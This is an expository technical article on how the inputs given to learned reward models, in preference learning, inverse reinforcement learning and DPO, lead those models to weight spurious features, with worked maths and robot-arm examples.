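# How the Choice of Inputs Leads Learned Reward Models to Rely on Spurious Features

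## What does a reward model learn from, and what can it see?

A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to a robot's state at one moment, a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions), or a chatbot's response. Engineers fit the function to human judgements instead of writing it by hand, then train or steer an agent towards behaviour that scores highly. The method is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. One known fault is that a reward model may score behaviour by a feature that merely accompanied good behaviour in the examples people judged. How easily that happens depends partly on which inputs the engineers supply.

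In a video game the points can serve as the reward, but most tasks have no such score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to construct one. A rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted. A person could watch the robot and reward it directly, but reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The usual compromise is to collect a modest number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use the model to score the rest. Nearly all of the behaviour it scores is therefore behaviour that no person has judged.

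### Two ways to fit a reward

The first way uses preference pairs. An annotator looks at two trajectories, often clips a second or two long, and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, engineers assume that the annotator picks trajectory A over trajectory B with probability

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(R(\tau_A)-R(\tau_B)\right)}},\qquad R(\tau)=\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} r(s,a),$$

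where r(s, a) is the model's score for taking action a in state s, and R(τ), the score of a whole trajectory τ, is the sum over its steps. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. An equivalent form takes the exponential of each score and divides A's by the sum of both. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that annotators actually made become as probable as possible.

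The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every trajectory's score changes no prediction. The annotator also judges each clip as a whole, so the label doesn't indicate which step, or which property of that step, led to the preference. The fitting procedure has to divide the credit among them. Christiano and colleagues allowed for annotator error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, and when someone called two clips equally good, they recorded half a vote for each.

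The same formula applies to language models, with a single score r(x, y) for a whole response y to a prompt x. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the common design, in which engineers take a copy of the language model and add a final layer that outputs one number.

The second way starts from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the ordinary problem backwards: given behaviour that someone presents as good, find the reward that it maximises. Ng and Russell, who set out three algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), already named degeneracy as a key issue, because many rewards make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the ambiguity by assuming that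 people choose trajectories with a probability that rises exponentially with reward:

$$P(\tau\mid\theta)=\exp\big(R_\theta(\tau)\big)\,/\,Z(\theta).$$

Here θ denotes the reward's parameters, and Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentials over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. If there are only two possible trajectories, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Ziebart and colleagues learned a reward from the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 counts, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns, and made the reward a weighted sum of those counts. They then adjusted the weights until the model's predicted routes had the same average counts as the drivers' routes. If a driver avoided a street because of its potholes, the data would include the choice but not the potholes, and the fit would have to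 attribute the choice to the listed features. Ziebart and colleagues call recovering a person's exact weights an ill-posed problem. They guarantee that the learner will do as well as the demonstrator if the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features, but not that it will find the demonstrator's reasons.

### From score to behaviour

Once a reward model is trained, an agent optimises it. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to maximise the sum of predicted rewards while people continue to compare new clips. A robot arm can instead execute the candidate trajectory with the highest total score, as in *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025). For language models, the standard objective is the expected reward minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the new policy π has moved from a reference policy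 π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training. The penalty keeps the agent near the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate. Further away, a high score may be a poor guide to quality. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) use the term reward misidentification for cases where a learned reward does well on held-out comparisons but produces bad behaviour when an agent optimises it.

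Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward r, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\,/\,Z(x).$$

Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one response's score from the other's. The resulting expression contains only the policy and the reference, so engineers can train the policy directly on the preference pairs. β log(π/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward, which is high for responses that training has made more probable than they were under the reference. Rafailov and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that this form can represent every reward compatible with Bradley–Terry,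 up to a shift for each prompt. DPO can therefore represent any reward that fits the pairs, including incorrect ones.

### One scene in four representations

A reward model receives only numbers that describe a scene. The input representation is the form those numbers take. For example, the scene might be a robot arm with seven joints above a table that holds a large red box and a small blue one.

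Seven joint angles, measured by the arm's own sensors, give a compact description of the scene. They leave out the boxes, so a reward that takes only joint angles cannot depend on which box the arm picks up.

A scene can be represented by Cartesian positions, which are x, y and z coordinates for the gripper and each object, perhaps with rotations and dimensions. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues use 19 such numbers for a task with a table, a laptop and a person. The survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) describes inputs of this kind as interpretable and needing little data, but they rely on accurate sensing that is rarely available outside controlled settings. They also contain only what the designer thought to list. If the list gives each box's position but not its size, training cannot make the reward depend on size.

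A colour camera image of the scene at 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. They capture the boxes' size and colour, along with shadows, the grain of the table and whatever is behind it. If the camera moves and the boxes don't, most of these numbers change, but the boxes' three-dimensional coordinates stay the same. *ViewPACT* (2026) starts from this contrast.

An embedding is a shorter list of numbers that a pretrained network computes from the image. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), an image encoder called R3M turns the camera picture into 512 numbers, and the system appends five more for the gripper's three coordinates, its rotation, and whether it is open or closed. An engineer who wanted to withhold colour from the reward model would not know which of the 512 to remove, because they don't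 have plain meanings as the gripper's five do.

Some of these descriptions determine others. For an arm with two links of lengths l₁ and l₂ and joint angles θ₁ and θ₂, the fingertip sits at

$$x=l_1\cos\theta_1+l_2\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2),\qquad y=l_1\sin\theta_1+l_2\sin(\theta_1+\theta_2),$$

so anyone who has the angles has the position. The reverse computation, inverse kinematics, is also routine, but it usually has more than one answer: a two-link arm can reach most points with its elbow bent either way, and a seven-joint arm in infinitely many ways. The encoder computes the embedding from the pixels. Going from pixels to positions takes estimation, which *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls notoriously difficult when one object hides another.

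Engineers often supply several of these descriptions at once. In Reacher, for example, a standard simulated task, a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target. The documentation for Farama Foundation's *Reacher* lists ten inputs: the cosines of the two joint angles, their sines, the two coordinates of the target, the two angular velocities, and the two components of the vector from target to fingertip. The last two follow from the first six by the formula above and a subtraction. Each sine also follows from its cosine, except for the sign. Only the velocities can't be computed from the other inputs at the same moment, and even those can be estimated from the angles at successive moments.

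*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes the drawbacks of giving a reward model a few hand-picked features and of giving it the raw state. A short list of features limits which rewards the model can express, whether the reward is a weighted sum or a neural network, because the model cannot use a feature that was left out. The raw state avoids that limit, but then many functions fit the same human input. If a person demonstrates carrying a cup around a laptop, they may care about the laptop, want the cup upright, or like curved paths. The inputs a model needs also depend on the form of the reward function. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) describes a mini-golf robot with eight targets of differing worth. A weighted sum needs several inputs, such as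 the distance to each target, to express every possible ranking of the targets, while a nonlinear reward can do so with only the speed and angle of the shot.

### The large box that is always red

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every training pair compares a large red box with a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the large one. A reward model can fit these pairs without error by scoring how red the box is. It may then favour a small red box over a large blue one.

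Size is the causal feature here because it determines how good the behaviour is according to the person whose judgement the model is learning. Colour is a spurious feature because it correlates with good behaviour in the training data but does not make the behaviour good. A distractor is any input that does not affect the true reward, whether or not the model relies on it. Colour and the brightness of the ceiling lamp are both distractors, even if the brightness varies at random. Redundant inputs carry some or all of the same information, so some of them predict others, as the width of a box predicts its volume.

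Two features can be redundant in every situation or only in the training data. Width in centimetres and width in inches always carry the same information, so a model can use either and give the same scores. Redness and size match only in the training pairs. The training data alone cannot show which kind of redundancy is present.

Whether a feature counts as causal or as a distractor also depends on which other features the model receives. In Reacher, the true reward falls as the fingertip gets farther from the target and as the motors exert more effort. Tien and colleagues therefore label the target-to-fingertip vector as causal, and the sines, cosines and target coordinates as distractors. Without that vector, the model could work out the distance only from those distractors.

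Information theory shows why more data of the same kind does not help with the boxes. Bıyık and colleagues express the information an answer gives about the reward as the uncertainty about the answer beforehand minus the uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known. The uncertainty about a two-way comparison is highest when both answers are equally likely, and even then it is one bit, so one comparison gives at most one bit of information. It gives less if the learner could mostly predict the answer (about 0.47 bits at 90% confidence) or if the annotator is unreliable. Allowing "equally good" as a third answer raises the maximum only to about 1.6 bits. Picking one reward out of a thousand equally likely candidates therefore takes at least ten two-way comparisons, even if the annotator makes no mistakes and each question halves the remaining candidates.

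Pairs of a large red box and a small blue one provide far less information than the maximum possible. "Prefer large" and "prefer red" predict the same answer for every such pair, so even ten thousand answers provide zero bits about which rule is right. Adding one pair with a large blue box and a small red one would distinguish the two rules.

When several inputs predict people's judgements equally well, what determines which of them a reward model relies on, and how much depends on the engineer's choice of inputs? Can training for invariance, selecting causal features or asking people which inputs matter make the model rely on the right ones? If so, does it still rely on them once an agent optimises the score?

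## Why do overlapping inputs leave the true reward undetermined?

Suppose the reward model for the box-lifting arm receives two inputs, the size of the box x_c and its redness x_s, and scores a box by the weighted sum w_c x_c + w_s x_s. If the two inputs are equal in every training example, the score is (w_c + w_s) x_c, and only the sum of the weights affects it. Weights of 3 and 0 give every training pair the same Bradley–Terry probability as weights of 0 and 3, or of 10 and −7. The training loss is therefore the same, as is the accuracy on held-out pairs in which the two inputs are also equal. The data don't determine how the sum is divided between the two weights, which usually depends on a penalty on large weights or the path that training takes.

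### Inputs that always agree

Engineers often penalize the sum of a model's squared weights, a method known as ridge regression or weight decay, to keep the model from fitting noise. Suppose the model receives the causal feature once and m copies of the spurious feature, and the data fix only the total weight, W. Evening out two unequal weights lowers the sum of their squares, so the penalty is smallest when every input gets W/(m+1). If size is the causal feature and the model receives nine copies of redness, size gets 10% of the total weight and redness gets 90%.

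The table shows this for W = 3 and two boxes, one a unit larger than the other. The last three columns give the model's probability that a person prefers the larger box.

| Copies of redness | Weight on size | Total weight on redness | Larger box is redder, as in training | Both boxes the same colour | Smaller box is redder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 82% | 50% |
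| 2 | 1 | 2 | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 95% | 57% | 8% |

The four models are indistinguishable on the training pairs. When the colours are swapped, the model scores both items in a pair equally if there is one copy, and two copies are enough to reverse the ranking.

Statisticians call this equal sharing the grouping effect. *A Component Lasso* (2013) states that a regression method should give identical predictors equal coefficients. That is reasonable when the predictors will stay identical. The effect doesn't depend on an explicit penalty. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so identical inputs whose weights start at zero keep equal weights at every step.

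Changing an input's units can have the same effect as copying it. If redness enters once but on a scale k times as large as size, the weights with the smallest sum of squares give redness a share of k²/(1+k²) of the score. A factor of 3 therefore has the same effect as nine copies. A factor of 100, the difference between metres and centimetres, leaves size with about 0.01% of the score. Dividing each input by its standard deviation removes the effect of units but not of copies, which can occur when a robot's state vector describes the same fact in several coordinates.

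The lasso instead penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, so every split of a total weight of 3 into non-negative parts receives the same penalty. If one input is on a larger scale, the lasso puts all the weight there, because a smaller weight then produces the same score. Inputs in real data are rarely exactly identical, and *Dual Lasso Selector* (2017) notes that the lasso tends to select a single predictor from a highly correlated group. *Trace Lasso* (2011) calls its behaviour in such cases very unstable, whereas the squared penalty shrinks correlated weights together and gives stable results. If chance variation in the sample determines which of ten near-identical inputs the lasso keeps, the causal one has about a one in ten chance of being kept. A short list of selected inputs is therefore no evidence that the causal one is on it.

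### Inputs that nearly always agree

Now suppose that redness matches size in most training pairs but not in all. The mismatches make it possible to tell the two apart, but there may be few of them. Ordinary linear regression shows how much this costs. With two standardised inputs whose correlation is ρ, n examples and noise of variance σ², the variance of each estimated weight is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat w)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

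The last factor, the variance inflation factor, is about 10 at ρ = 0.95 and about 50 at ρ = 0.99. So at ρ = 0.99, it takes about 5,000 examples to estimate a weight as precisely as 100 examples would if the inputs were uncorrelated.

For example, let the true weights be 1 for size and 0 for redness, with 100 examples and a noise variance of 1. If the inputs were uncorrelated, each weight would have a standard error of 0.1. At a correlation of ρ = 0.99, the standard error is 0.71, so a fit of 0.4 for size and 0.6 for redness would not be unusual. The errors in the two weights nearly cancel, so the sum of the weights still has a standard error of 0.1. Predictions therefore stay accurate as long as the correlation lasts. On new cases from the same source, the expected squared error from misestimated weights is 0.02 for any value of ρ. If the correlation changes to −0.99, that error rises to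 about 2, which is twice the variance of the true reward.

A squared penalty makes these estimates vary less but biases them. If the engineer in this example adds 0.05 times the sum of squared weights to the mean squared error, the learned weights average 0.57 for size and 0.40 for redness, compared with true values of 1 and 0.

These formulas are only a guide for preference pairs, because Bradley–Terry fitting is logistic regression on the difference between two trajectories' features. The relevant correlations are therefore between those differences. Each pair contributes to the precision of the estimate in proportion to p(1−p), where p is the probability of the preferred answer, so a pair with p = 0.95 contributes about a fifth as much as an even one. Precision still depends on how much the features vary. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*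 (2023) bounds the error of a reward fitted to comparisons by maximum likelihood, weighting the error in each direction by how much the compared trajectories differ in that direction. If redness and size almost always differ together, the model can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on this weighted error.

### What happens with unlimited data

More pairs shrink these estimation errors as long as the features sometimes disagree. But in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue that the weight on the spurious feature generally does not go to zero, however many pairs are used. They analyse DPO for a policy whose log-probabilities are a weighted sum of features. The same equations cover an ordinary linear reward model if β is 1 and the reference weights are zero.

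Let Δφ be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let θ̃ be the learned weights, measured from the reference policy's. The loss on one pair is −log σ(β θ̃·Δφ), where σ is the logistic function. Its gradient is

$$-\beta\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta\cdot\Delta\phi)\big]\,\Delta\phi .$$

The bracket is close to zero for pairs that the model already ranks confidently, and close to one for pairs that it gets badly wrong. When the margin z = β θ̃·Δφ is small, σ(z) is approximately 1/2 + z/4, which makes the bracket 1/2 − z/4. Averaging over all pairs and setting the gradient to zero gives

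$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu+\frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\tilde\theta=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\Sigma\,\tilde\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu .$$

Here μ is the average of Δφ, which is the winners' average lead in each feature. Σ contains the average squares and products of these leads. The solution is also the least-squares fit when the target margin between winner and loser is the same for every pair.

With one causal feature c and one spurious feature s, solving the two equations gives

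$$\tilde\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s-\Sigma_{sc}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{sc}^2},\qquad
\tilde\theta_c=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{ss}\,\mu_c-\Sigma_{sc}\,\mu_s}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{sc}^2}.$$

Moya and colleagues distinguish two channels, either of which alone can give a spurious feature a nonzero weight. Mean bias, the μ_s term, occurs when winners have more of the spurious feature on average. Correlation leakage, the Σ_sc term, occurs when the difference between winner and loser in the spurious feature varies with their difference in the causal feature. But their formula subtracts the leakage term, so a positive correlation lowers the spurious weight.

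Take Σ_cc = Σ_ss = 1, Σ_sc = 0.8 and μ_c = μ_s = 0.5. The spurious weight is then (2/β)(0.5 − 0.4)/0.36, or about 0.56/β. The causal weight is the same, so redness counts as much as size. If winners lead in redness by only 0.4 on average, the numerator is 0.4 − 0.4, the spurious weight vanishes, and the causal weight is 1/β. If μ_s is zero, the spurious weight is about −2.2/β, and the model penalises redness although winners are no less red than losers on average. (The typical margin in the first two examples is about 1, near the edge of the range in which the approximation is good. Moya and colleagues put the error in σ below 0.02 for margins up to 1 and below 0.12 up to 2.)

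Their theorem shows that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero if μ_s or Σ_sc is nonzero, meaning that exact cancellation occurs only on a set of problems with measure zero. A second theorem splits the performance loss after deployment into two parts. One part comes from estimating the weights with n pairs and shrinks roughly as 1/√n, apart from a small bias due to regularisation. The other is the gap between the best weights for the training distribution and those for the new one. More pairs from the training distribution can't close that gap, because they only bring the estimate closer to the training optimum. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is because both channels depend only on the training distribution.

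### Labels that depend only on the causal feature

The second theorem is a reason for concern only if the training optimum relies on the spurious feature. The optimum does not have to rely on that feature when people judge by the causal feature alone, even if the two features are strongly correlated.

To see why, call the trajectories in each pair A and B in random order, and let d_c and d_s be A's leads in the two features. Suppose the leads are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Among pairs with the same d_c, the average d_s is then (Σ_sc/Σ_cc) d_c. If people choose by the causal feature alone, their choice among those pairs has nothing to do with d_s. Reversing the sign of both leads whenever B wins turns A's leads into the winner's leads, and averaging gives

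$$\mu_s=\frac{\Sigma_{sc}}{\Sigma_{cc}}\,\mu_c .$$

It follows that Σ_cc μ_s − Σ_sc μ_c = 0, so the two channels cancel exactly, as they did in the example with μ_s = 0.4. The argument also holds for several causal and spurious features, and for noisy or noiseless choices. It holds without the Gaussian assumption too, as long as the average spurious lead is a linear function of the causal leads.

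Suppose the labels follow a Bradley–Terry model on the causal features, and no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. Then an exact fit to unlimited data puts no weight on redness, whatever the distribution of the features. The logistic loss is the negative log-likelihood of that model, so the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability is right for every pair. Only the true weights achieve this, and they are zero on the spurious feature. The linearised fit agrees when the true margins are small, which is the setting it is meant for.

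This is consistent with the theorem. If someone picked μ and Σ independently, cancellation would almost never happen. But labels that depend only on the causal feature make μ depend on Σ, which can put the problem in the exceptional set. The theorem is informative about preference data in which something breaks this dependence.

Moya and colleagues found similar evidence in an experiment using Gaussian features with five causal and five spurious dimensions, 10,000 pairs, and Bradley–Terry labels that depended only on the causal features. During 15,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the spurious weights rose past the predicted level, then drifted down but still ended above it. Meanwhile, the margins had grown too large for the linear approximation. When the team instead drew the winner-minus-loser differences directly from a Gaussian with a nonzero mean, so that no labelling rule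 tied μ to Σ, the weights approached the formula's prediction. A third experiment is harder to explain. The labels again depended only on causal features, with a correlation of 0.75, yet accuracy levelled off just below chance once the spurious features changed sign. The fit limited the length of the weight vector to 1, which can move weight to spurious features as a squared penalty does, but for features on equal scales that alone would not push accuracy below one half.

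### What breaks the cancellation

People may respond to redness themselves, in which case the model correctly learns their habit. But the model can put weight on this spurious feature even if people don't respond to it.

Noiseless labels can lead a reward model to rely on a spurious feature. Suppose every winning box is larger than the losing box by 1 or 3 units, equally often, and redder by 1 unit. Then μ_c = 2, μ_s = 1, Σ_cc = 5, Σ_sc = 2 and Σ_ss = 1. The linearised formula puts all the weight on redness and none on size, because only redness produces the same margin for every winner. However, the margins here are too large for the approximation to be accurate, and the exact logistic loss has no minimum, because doubling any weights that rank every pair correctly lowers the loss further. Continued gradient descent turns the weights towards the direction that separates winners from losers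 by the widest margin for a given weight length. In this example, that direction gives size and redness equal weight.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) describes a related mechanism in classifiers. As the number of training examples grows, a classifier that uses only the causal features needs larger weights to separate them by a fixed margin. If it also uses a spurious feature that matches the label in most examples, it needs the causal features only for the small minority where the spurious feature doesn't match. This takes much smaller weights overall, so the maximum-margin solution uses the spurious feature.

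A reward model may also rely on a spurious feature because it is misspecified. For example, the true reward may level off with size because any box above a certain size will hold the toys, while the reward model can only rise in a straight line. A feature that is either present or absent, such as red paint, may follow the levelling-off better and so improve the fit. Measurement error has a similar effect. If the size sensor is noisy and red paint usually means a large box, the colour contains information about the true size that the sensor reading lacks, so the best predictor on the training distribution uses both, however much data is collected from that distribution.

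Stopping training early can leave weight on a spurious feature even if further training would reduce that weight to zero. The first gradient step moves each weight in proportion to its μ, so in the example with μ_c = 0.5 and μ_s = 0.4, redness starts with 44% of the total weight. Under the linearised equations with small steps, the weight on redness grows to a peak, where it makes up 37% of the total, and then declines. The decline is slow because it is driven only by the difference between the two features, which varies little. Measured from the start of training, the weight takes about four times as long to fall to half its peak as it took to reach the peak.

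Research on neural networks finds similar orderings. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks trained by SGD learn differences in class means first, then covariances, and more complex statistics later. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model of training, the spurious feature dominates the output early on if the strengths of the two features meet a certain condition.

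### A test with 128,000 pairs

Moya and colleagues also tested whether more data helps a neural network. They gave each item a hidden quality that determined the preference labels. The network received ten causal inputs, ten spurious ones and a single shortcut, all passed through a fixed random network so that no input was separately visible. After training, they measured accuracy on pairs in which the spurious correlations were reversed. It stayed near 25% from 2,000 training pairs to 128,000, where guessing would give 50%. (Mixing in pairs of equal value, their proposed remedy, raised it.)

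The plateau is strong evidence that more of the same data can leave the reliance intact. It is weaker evidence for the two-channel theorem, because the causal inputs did not fully determine the labels. Each causal input was the hidden quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, while the shortcut had a coefficient of 6 on quality and noise of only 0.15. Taken at face value, those settings mean the shortcut gives quality to within about 0.025, while the average of the ten causal inputs is off by about 0.32. Even a perfect statistician with unlimited training data would rely on the shortcut. The experiment therefore represents a plausible case where the features that matter are hard to measure and a feature that accompanies them is easy to measure. It does not show that a network would keep using redness if it could measure size exactly and the labels followed size.

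### Which feature a network learns

How much a linear model relies on each input depends on a few visible quantities. A neural network must also extract features from its inputs, so its reliance on a feature depends partly on how easy that feature is to extract. Most of the evidence for this comes from image classifiers, but it likely applies to Bradley–Terry reward models too, because they are classifiers trained to distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones.

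Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. They built datasets from two hidden features embedded in 100 input dimensions and made a feature more available by amplifying it, which covers both increasing its magnitude and adding copies of it. They also varied how many nonlinear layers a network would have to undo to recover a feature. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. With an amplification of 64, networks over-relied on a feature that was right 85% of the time at the expense of one right 90%. This bias toward the more available feature was stronger in deeper networks.

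Linear models were relatively unbiased in these tests because, unlike in the weight-splitting example, the two features disagreed in some of the 3,200 training examples. The data could therefore determine a linear model's weights, and amplifying an input mostly led to a proportionally smaller weight. Input scale determines how a linear model splits weight between the features only when the data don't determine the split or a penalty has a strong influence.

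Hermann and colleagues derive how the two properties trade off in a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the amplification and μ is the distance in standard deviations from the feature's average to the boundary between the classes. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The less reliable feature therefore has the greater influence once its amplification exceeds about 1.24 times that of the other. The derivation uses several approximations, so this threshold is less certain than the conclusion that greater amplification can outweigh lower reliability.

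In images, a feature can be amplified simply by covering more area. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. The network favoured the larger shape, even when that shape's colour indicated the class less reliably. In photographs of birds against land or water, shrinking the background or removing its colour helped the network classify more birds correctly when the background was misleading. In a camera image of a robot's workspace, the table and the wall cover far more pixels than the object in the gripper.

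When two features each predict the label perfectly, a network can still rely only on the one that is easier to extract. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, who joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car for one class and a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck for the other. Either half was enough to classify every example, but the trained networks' predictions depended entirely on the digits and did not change when the photographs were replaced. Larger networks, regularisation and ensembles did not help. This tendency to use the simplest sufficient feature is known as simplicity bias. The 2026 paper also reports that the networks do learn something about the photographs, which appears in the highest-ranked components of what they learn. A feature can therefore be present inside a network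 without visibly affecting its output.

What makes a feature simple is partly a question of how fast a network learns it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability in this way, by how closely a feature matches the patterns that a given network fits fastest. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use a similar idea to predict when more data will help. They treat learning as a search for the shortest total description of the training labels. The description includes the bits needed to specify the model, L, and the extra bits that each of N examples costs because the model's predictions are imperfect, D. A network should then switch from the spurious feature to the causal one at

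$$N^*=\frac{L_{\text{causal}}-L_{\text{spurious}}}{D_{\text{spurious}}-D_{\text{causal}}}.$$

If the causal rule takes 2,000 more bits to specify than the shortcut and saves half a bit per example, the switch to the causal rule happens at 4,000 examples. It never happens if the causal rule is harder to learn and predicts no better. That would also explain the plateau at 25%, where the shortcut predicted better.

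Marty and colleagues tested the account on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. Across their settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Networks trained on few examples used colour, but with more examples they switched to the digit's shape. In a second set-up, more data led networks to rely on the watermarks, a spurious feature. The watermarks predicted the labels better than the shapes did, but using them required memorising many patterns, so networks did this only once the dataset was large enough to make it worthwhile. Extra data therefore favours whichever feature best predicts the training labels, which may not be the causal one.

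Finally, the training algorithm can change which feature a network relies on, even when the data is identical. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits to which they had added a single pixel whose position revealed the answer. SGD learns features in sequence, from strongest to weakest, while the newer optimiser Muon learns them all at about the same rate. When the pixel and the digit indicated different answers, the SGD-trained network's answer more often matched the digit, and the Muon-trained network's more often matched the pixel. As they made the pixel brighter, it became the stronger feature, and Muon became the better choice for recognising digits without it.

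## How does the choice of state variables change the reward a robot learns?

An engineer choosing inputs for a robot's reward model can include too many, leave out one that matters, or supply the right information in a form the model can't easily use. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) met all three problems with one seven-jointed arm in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, which studies what a robot should do when none of its features can explain a person's correction. For example, a person pushes the arm aside as it carries a cup over a laptop, but the reward has no input for the distance to the laptop.

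### Teaching a feature with traces

The person teaches the missing feature with feature traces. A feature here is a function φ that assigns each state a number, such as how close the gripper is to being over the laptop. A feature trace is a sequence of states along which that number steadily falls. To record one, the person places the gripper directly above the laptop, guides the arm outwards and stops at a comfortable distance. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights. For most features, they don't have to assign numbers to states themselves.

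A small neural network then learns φ from the order of the states. Each state in a trace should have a higher value than the states after it, so Bobu and colleagues fit the Bradley–Terry model to these ordered pairs, with feature values in place of rewards. A trace of 40 states contains 780 ordered pairs, so a few traces give a large training set, although the pairs are far from independent. The orderings alone don't make values comparable across traces, so the network could give one trace's starting state a value of 0.9 and another's 0.4. A second loss term therefore pairs the starting states of different traces, and also their end states, with a target probability of 50%. Ten traces yield only 90 such pairs, so training gives them extra weight.

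Once the network has learned the feature, the robot adds it to its list and uses the original push to work out the feature's weight in the reward.

Bobu and colleagues tested six features. They recorded 20 traces for each of the four simpler ones and 40 for the other two, then trained on subsets of the traces. In a longer 2022 account, they report that four traces were enough for the height above the table and the distance from the laptop. In the reward-learning tests, they compared the method with a neural network that learned a reward from demonstrations and took the raw coordinates and the already known features as inputs. The rewards with a taught feature were closer to the true reward at every amount of data, although the demonstrations contained more states than the traces.

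### Ninety-seven numbers for one arm

A full description of this arm and its surroundings has 97 numbers: 7 joint angles, 21 coordinates for joint positions, 6 coordinates for two objects, and 63 entries of the rotation matrices that describe each joint's orientation. The angles and object coordinates, 13 numbers in all, determine the other 84.

With all 97 inputs, the network frequently relied on spurious correlations, and the learned features generalised less well. Bobu and colleagues note that more traces, and more varied ones, could in principle fix this. To spare people that work, they cut the inputs to 36: the 27 coordinates of joints and objects, and the 9 entries of the gripper's rotation matrix.

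Even with that list, networks that received positions and orientation together had higher errors than networks that received only one of the two, on all six features and with any number of traces. The spurious correlations significantly harmed the learning of two features. These were the distance to a person, with a wider margin in front of them than at their side, and the distance to a laptop placed where it had never been during training.

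Even the 27 coordinates were too many for the "between objects" feature, whose value is high above either of two objects and somewhat lower in the gap between them. The network learned the feature's general shape from these inputs but missed the finer structure. It recovered that structure too when the 18 coordinates of the arm's other joints were left out and it received only the 9 coordinates of the gripper and the two objects.

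This result seems to conflict with the 36-input test in the same paper, which lists "between objects" among the features that spurious correlations did not harm. Both results could hold if the surplus joint positions, which are in both the 27-input and 36-input sets, did most of the harm and adding the orientation did little further harm. The evidence for the gain from 9 inputs is also a visual comparison of maps of the learned feature, which is weaker evidence than a measured error.

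The arm's geometry may explain why the other joints' positions mislead the network. When a person guides the gripper away from the laptop, the wrist and elbow move too, so along the traces their positions predict the feature almost as well as the gripper's does. Away from the traces, their positions can be less reliable predictors, because a seven-jointed arm can hold its gripper in one place with its elbow in many different positions. Bobu and colleagues measured errors on 10,000 states sampled uniformly from those the arm can reach, many of them far from any trace.

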